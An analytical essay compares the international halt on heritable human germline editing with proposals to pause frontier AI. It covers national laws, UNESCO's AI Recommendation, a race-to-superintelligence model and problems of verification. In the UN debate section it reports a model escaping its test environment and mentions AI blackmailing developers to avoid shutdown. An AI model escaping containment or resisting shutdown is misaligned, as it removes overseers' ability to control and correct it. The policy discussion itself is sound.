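*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) has the best count of national rules. It surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies, including guidelines and treaties, in 96. None of them allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Zou and colleagues counted 70 with clear policies against it. Only about 30 countries had outlawed the practice directly or indirectly, according to Scientific American in 2019. Rules on editing embryos in the laboratory were much less settled. Eleven countries permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions) and 56 had no policy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

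Binding law keeps ordinary clinics from offering germline editing, and much of it is older than the IBC's report. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) lists pre-2015 statutes in Germany, Canada and Australia, alongside the Oviedo Convention. China's criminal provision is newer, but it followed the He Jiankui scandal. In the United States, Congress has achieved much the same result through spending rules that bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for germline editing trials, which cannot legally start without its approval.

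Research funding rules are weaker, because an American laboratory that cannot get federal money can look for private or foreign funders, and some have found them. Professional norms restrain some of the work that funding rules do not. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, described a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. Such an agreement depends on people wanting to keep their colleagues' respect, and it restrains companies less.

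Technical difficulty has probably mattered most among scientists who favour germline editing in principle. Baltimore hoped it would one day spare people from disease but still thought it unsafe in 2019. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that mosaicism remains an obstacle because a clinic would have to destroy an embryo to check all its cells. Demand is also small. The norm has held while hardly any serious scientist thought the technique was ready, so nobody knows whether it would hold if the technique worked.

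The IBC's own contribution to any of this is hard to identify. Its report may have added to a general sense of international disapproval, which would leave few traces. The wording from 2015 that did survive was the summit's. China's 2024 ethical guidelines echo it, calling clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" until scientists have resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there is "a broad social consensus".

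### New pressure in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international halt to clinical use of germline editing. The fixed term postpones the question of who decides when the technique is safe. All three organisations come from the somatic field and, like Lanphier's group in 2015, wanted to protect it. The American society had already asked the US government in 2019 to lead a binding global moratorium, in a letter with 62 signatories.

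In 2020, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University tried CRISPR-Cas9 on embryos. In about half of them the repair failed, and they lost long stretches of DNA or had damage to a whole chromosome. In a new experiment, posted on 1 June 2026, the team used base editing, which changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. They targeted a cholesterol gene and the genes for fetal haemoglobin, and found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities. Most of the edited embryos were still mosaic, though, and embryos stopped developing if the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) lists off-target edits among the remaining problems. Egli called clinical use premature.

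This was the kind of laboratory research that the Washington organisers had wanted to proceed, and Chinese teams had used base editing in embryos since 2017. The commercial interest surrounding it alarmed people. One author worked for Nucleus Genomics, an American firm that tests embryos for disease and also predicts traits such as height and IQ. Its chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, called embryo editing a natural addition to its services, though not one it could offer soon, according to *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报. Another company, Genomic Prediction, helped fund the study. Preventive, an American start-up, had announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing.

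Greely worried that a rich person could set up a fertility and gene-testing laboratory for a few million dollars and produce sick children. Fyodor Urnov, who co-wrote the 2015 call to stop even research, thought the study would only feed enthusiasm for designer babies. Egli replied that careful research exposes the risks and so discourages misuse. His results support him on that point, but a company may use the same paper as a list of problems to solve.

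Some of the rules are also under pressure. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". In July 2026 The Christian Institute's *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’* welcomed a warning from the *Guardian* against lifting a ban on gene-edited people. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that ways of reversing an edit would undermine the case for prohibition. Reversal would address the worry about later generations better than the worry about the first child, who might already have suffered from a faulty edit.

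South Africa's 2024 research guidelines included a section on heritable editing that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging in tone than other countries' guidelines. The country's research ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 began a new consultation but made no decisions. Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued there that the constitution's protection of reproductive autonomy should cover germline editing, which would require the state to justify any restriction.

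That same month, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called in *JAMA*, an American medical journal, for enforceable international rules before embryo editing moves towards clinical use. They want scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Eleven years earlier, the IBC had asked states to give up acting alone on heritable changes, but no international body yet has the power to make them comply.

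## Is the 2015 call a good precedent for pausing AI?

Campaigners for an AI pause have cited germline editing as a technology that people managed to stop. The best-known appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), does not mention the International Bioethics Committee. It is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wrote that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies and gave four examples in a footnote: human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function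 research, in which scientists make a microbe more dangerous to study it.

The list is odd as a set of precedents for a pause, since nobody wants to resume eugenics later and the IBC wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning. Germline editing is a better example because many scientists expect that halt to end one day. But the signatories gave no source and did not say who had paused the work. Older laws, spending rules, professional norms and a technique that worked badly all contributed to the halt.

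In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute preferred another precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, which followed a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists and government experts at the conference prohibited certain experiments and wrote safety rules for the rest. Asilomar is a fairly good precedent for a six-month pause because the biologists went back to work once they had rules. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft also likens AI to recombinant DNA in *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*.

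Others do have CRISPR in mind. Public Health Post's *Science, Fast and Slow* cites private moratoria that holders of some CRISPR patents have imposed on certain lines of research. In October 2026 NPR asked whether AI leaders could follow gene-editing scientists. These precedents differ from the request by UNESCO's advisers and are arguably better, since the scientists and patent holders were restraining their own field.

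### UNESCO's reply, and its own text on AI

UNESCO responded to the pause letter on 30 March 2023, as Musto reported in *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* (2023). According to Allinson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, UNESCO mentioned the letter and then urged all governments to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence immediately, saying that it "provides all the necessary safeguards". UNESCO took no position for or against a pause, though this wording might suggest that it thought one unnecessary. The letter's signatories feared losing control of machines smarter than people, whereas UNESCO listed discrimination, disinformation and privacy as its concerns. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless counted the response as a success, saying UNESCO had "leveraged our letter".

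UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a kind of government backing that the 2015 report never had. The General Conference commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later.

| | IBC report, 2015 | AI Recommendation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | A committee of independent experts | UNESCO's 193 member states |
| Legal force | None; advice to states | None; states apply it "on a voluntary basis" and report every four years |
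| What it would stop | Germline editing, at least in the clinic | Two uses of AI |
| When the halt would end | Not before proof of safety and efficacy | No end intended |

In paragraph 26, the states declared that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". (Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly.) Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the text, said such technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The newspaper called the clause a ban, which is too strong for a voluntary text. The clause also does not pause development. A company could train a model of any size and still comply, as long as nobody used it for social scoring or mass surveillance. Paragraph 36 does not pause development either. In it, the states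 agreed that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

Paragraph 25 of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the closest the document comes to limiting development. It says that no process in an AI system's life cycle, including research and design, should exceed what a legitimate aim requires, and that where harm is possible, someone should assess the risk and prevent the harm. A government could use the paragraph to justify stopping a dangerous training run, but it would have to make most of the argument itself. In the preamble, the states noted that addressing ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation and development". This may be why they could agree on AI in two years, after failing for much longer to agree on a cloning treaty.

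Campaigners can cite the 2015 report's call for a pause, but no government voted for it, and the Recommendation that 193 governments did vote for does not call for a pause.

### The UN debate in late 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he asked for limits on AI's capabilities as well as its uses. He called on the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). As a rough test, he said that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". In July, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging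 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Türk followed the speech with an open letter on 14 September. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) carries the UN's summary, which contains no call for a moratorium and no mention of gene editing. Türk called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted governments to make the companies they host report serious incidents and examine their effects on human rights, and to verify what the companies' models can do. He also wrote that "no country can govern this technology alone", which is much the same point the IBC had made about gene editing.

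Türk welcomed an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published two days earlier. Amodei wanted companies to keep developing AI but take the time needed for safeguards, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. A company could follow this proposal by slowing development without ever stopping it.

On 29 September, civil society groups called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, usually understood as the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They wanted it to start at once and to stop companies from developing such models as well as from deploying or selling them. Their joint statement, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), also asks investors to stop financing frontier AI. It compares AI with pharmaceuticals, aviation and "controversial weapons", industries where binding rules already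 exist. These may be shrewder comparisons than germline editing, because regulators enforce those rules.

The IBC's request can be a useful analogy if the halt on germline editing depended on conditions that also hold for AI, but it cannot bind anyone as a precedent.

### A pregnancy and a training run

A moratorium on germline editing is easier to define than a pause on AI. A clinic either transfers an edited embryo to a womb or it doesn't, so regulators can describe the prohibited act in one sentence that will mean the same thing in 20 years. AI capability is a matter of degree, and it changes every few months. UNESCO's member states declined to define AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology.

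The 2023 letter drew its line at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not say how to measure power. The Future of Life Institute replied to this objection that the total computation used in training is a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold. This is a decent reply, because inspectors could apply such a threshold before training starts, and laws are full of somewhat arbitrary numbers. But developers learn to train more powerful models with the same computation, so somebody would have to keep lowering the threshold. Unlike a moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos, a moratorium on AI therefore needs a standing body with the power to revise the threshold.

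The civil society groups defined frontier AI by its "potential to cause severe or widespread harm", which covers the right thing but requires judging a model before anyone has built it. Türk's test is easier to apply, because an AI that has escaped is easy to recognise, but by then the developer has already trained it.

Public release is as clear a line in AI as pregnancy is in gene editing, but it would probably come too late. An edited embryo in a dish harms nobody outside the laboratory, so regulators can wait until somebody wants to use it. An AI model that breaks out of its test environment can do damage before its developer has decided whether to release it. A pause on AI would therefore have to start at training, which corresponds to embryo research, the stage the gene-editing scientists disagreed about most.

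### The price of stopping

Governments have given up very little by halting germline editing. Few couples need the procedure, no army wants it, and the field's best-known start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Shortly after a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work), Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue it with more than $53 billion of investment, over 1,700 times what Preventive had raised.

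The International Bioethics Committee worried about a race even in gene editing, and asked companies not to evade one country's restrictions by moving to another with weaker rules. The temptation to race is far greater with AI, and critics of a pause argue that a country that stops alone gives its rival the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made that argument about China.

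In 2023, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they can't control. The first reply doesn't help the civil society groups, because their moratorium has no fixed end. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) turns the second reply into a model.

In one model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state can win safely, lose safely or share in a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, pausing is completely safe, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends largely on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it means a loss of 1 for a state, the expected loss from racing is 0.15, which looks acceptable for a good chance of winning. If it means a loss of 10, the expected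 loss is 1.5, more than winning is worth. The choice also depends on factors such as how far ahead the leader is and how much the loser suffers. The model produces four situations.

| Situation | Leading state | Trailing state | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe far more than losing |
| Trust | Pauses if the other does | Pauses if the other does | Both prefer a joint pause but fear cheating |
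| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The trailing state sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races | The fear of being overtaken is greater, typically when the states are level |

Stopping is easier in this model when the winner would have a smaller advantage over the loser, and when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. So it may be easier to agree on a pause early, while states are still unsure the technology is possible.

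Roussel and colleagues show that a pause need not be altruistic. They provide much less evidence about whether one is likely, and concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. Their evidence that governments are growing more afraid consists largely of open letters and opinion polls, such as one in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Voters' opinions are only indirect evidence of what a defence ministry will do. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, though that is no reason to reject the mathematics.

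In this model, a halt on germline editing was easy to keep. The first country to allow editing would have gained almost nothing over its rivals, so no state had much reason to race. The halt's survival is therefore little evidence of whether states would keep one that meant giving up a large advantage.

### Who could cheat, and who would notice

A pause on AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because it would involve fewer actors. Thousands of fertility clinics and biology laboratories could attempt what He Jiankui did, and might hide it as he did. The Future of Life Institute described its 2023 call as addressing "a very small pool of actors". Training a frontier model takes large amounts of computing hardware, which the letter's signatories wanted regulators to track. A chip maker or cloud company could also refuse to supply a large training run, much as a CRISPR patent holder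 can refuse a licence.

Detecting a breach is only useful if somebody will punish it. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, Jennifer Doudna recalls how quickly China acted against He Jiankui. But he was a single researcher whose work had embarrassed his country. A government is much less likely to treat a leading AI company that way if it sees the company as a national asset, and imprisonment is not an option when the violator is itself a government.

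Doudna also hopes for a culture of responsible use, based on a sense of belonging to one international community that she thinks most scientists share. The September 2026 agreement among AI executives may be the start of something similar. But scientists want their colleagues' approval and have to publish to get it, whereas a company can train a model and use it internally without telling anyone. Roussel and colleagues list the lack of ways to verify an AI agreement as one of the practical obstacles to a moratorium.

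A single breach of an AI pause could also do far more harm than a breach of a germline editing moratorium. When He Jiankui broke the rules, he put only three children, their parents and perhaps their descendants at risk. A germline moratorium that 95% of countries observe therefore prevents most of the harm it is meant to prevent, although the IBC feared that one permissive country would be enough to undo a halt. Losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it and its rivals alike, so a single capable state outside the agreement could defeat the purpose of a pause. This gives every government a stake in the others' behaviour that was mostly missing in 2015. An AI pause therefore has to include nearly everyone who could break it, and the 2023 letter did call for one that included "all key actors".

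### What could continue during a pause

Germline editing was easier to give up because somatic treatments, embryo testing and, in many countries, laboratory work on embryos all continued. The people with the most money and talent in gene editing lost nothing by the halt, and some of them wanted it.

The pause letter's signatories tried to offer AI companies something comparable. They did not want to halt AI development in general, and they asked laboratories to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The institute added that companies could keep selling their existing products. Under those terms, a hospital could keep using its current model, and researchers would have plenty to do. The 2026 statement allows much less because it also covers deployment and sale. It would take away income that companies already have, which is much harder to ask than giving up a future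 product.

Gene editing illustrates a limit on what research during a pause can establish. The Guangzhou team got clean results in a cell line but not in embryos. AI researchers who can study only today's models may have the same problem, because a safety method that works on them may fail on a more powerful model, and someone would eventually have to train that model to find out. The IBC's requirement of proof faced this difficulty too, though embryologists can at least test a method in embryos without producing a child.

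### Ending the pause

The proposed AI pauses would end in quite different ways. In 2023 the signatories asked for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute admitted within days that the wider governance measures would take longer. A fixed term makes the end date clear, but this one was too short for the work planned for it.

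In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute no longer set an end date. It called for a prohibition that would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". The organisers of the Washington summit set nearly the same conditions for germline editing in December 2015. In 11 years nobody has settled how to measure a societal consensus on edited babies, and there is no obvious reason it should be easier for superintelligence. Supporters might answer that this is acceptable because the burden should fall on those who want to go ahead, but then they are asking for something close to a ban, and governments will treat it as one.

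The civil society groups set five conditions in 2026, most of which concern institutions. Independent assessors must certify models before release, against internationally agreed standards. Companies must disclose their safety spending, incidents and failed tests. They must also look for harms throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability if they don't. Sectors such as health and finance must have strict controls. These conditions are more practical than proof of safety because anyone could check whether a country had passed such laws. The remaining condition is that governments prohibit systems with capabilities "that cannot be reliably controlled", including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it. A regulator applying this condition would have to decide how much evidence of control is enough. The IBC never said who should make that kind of decision,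 even for a single edited gene.
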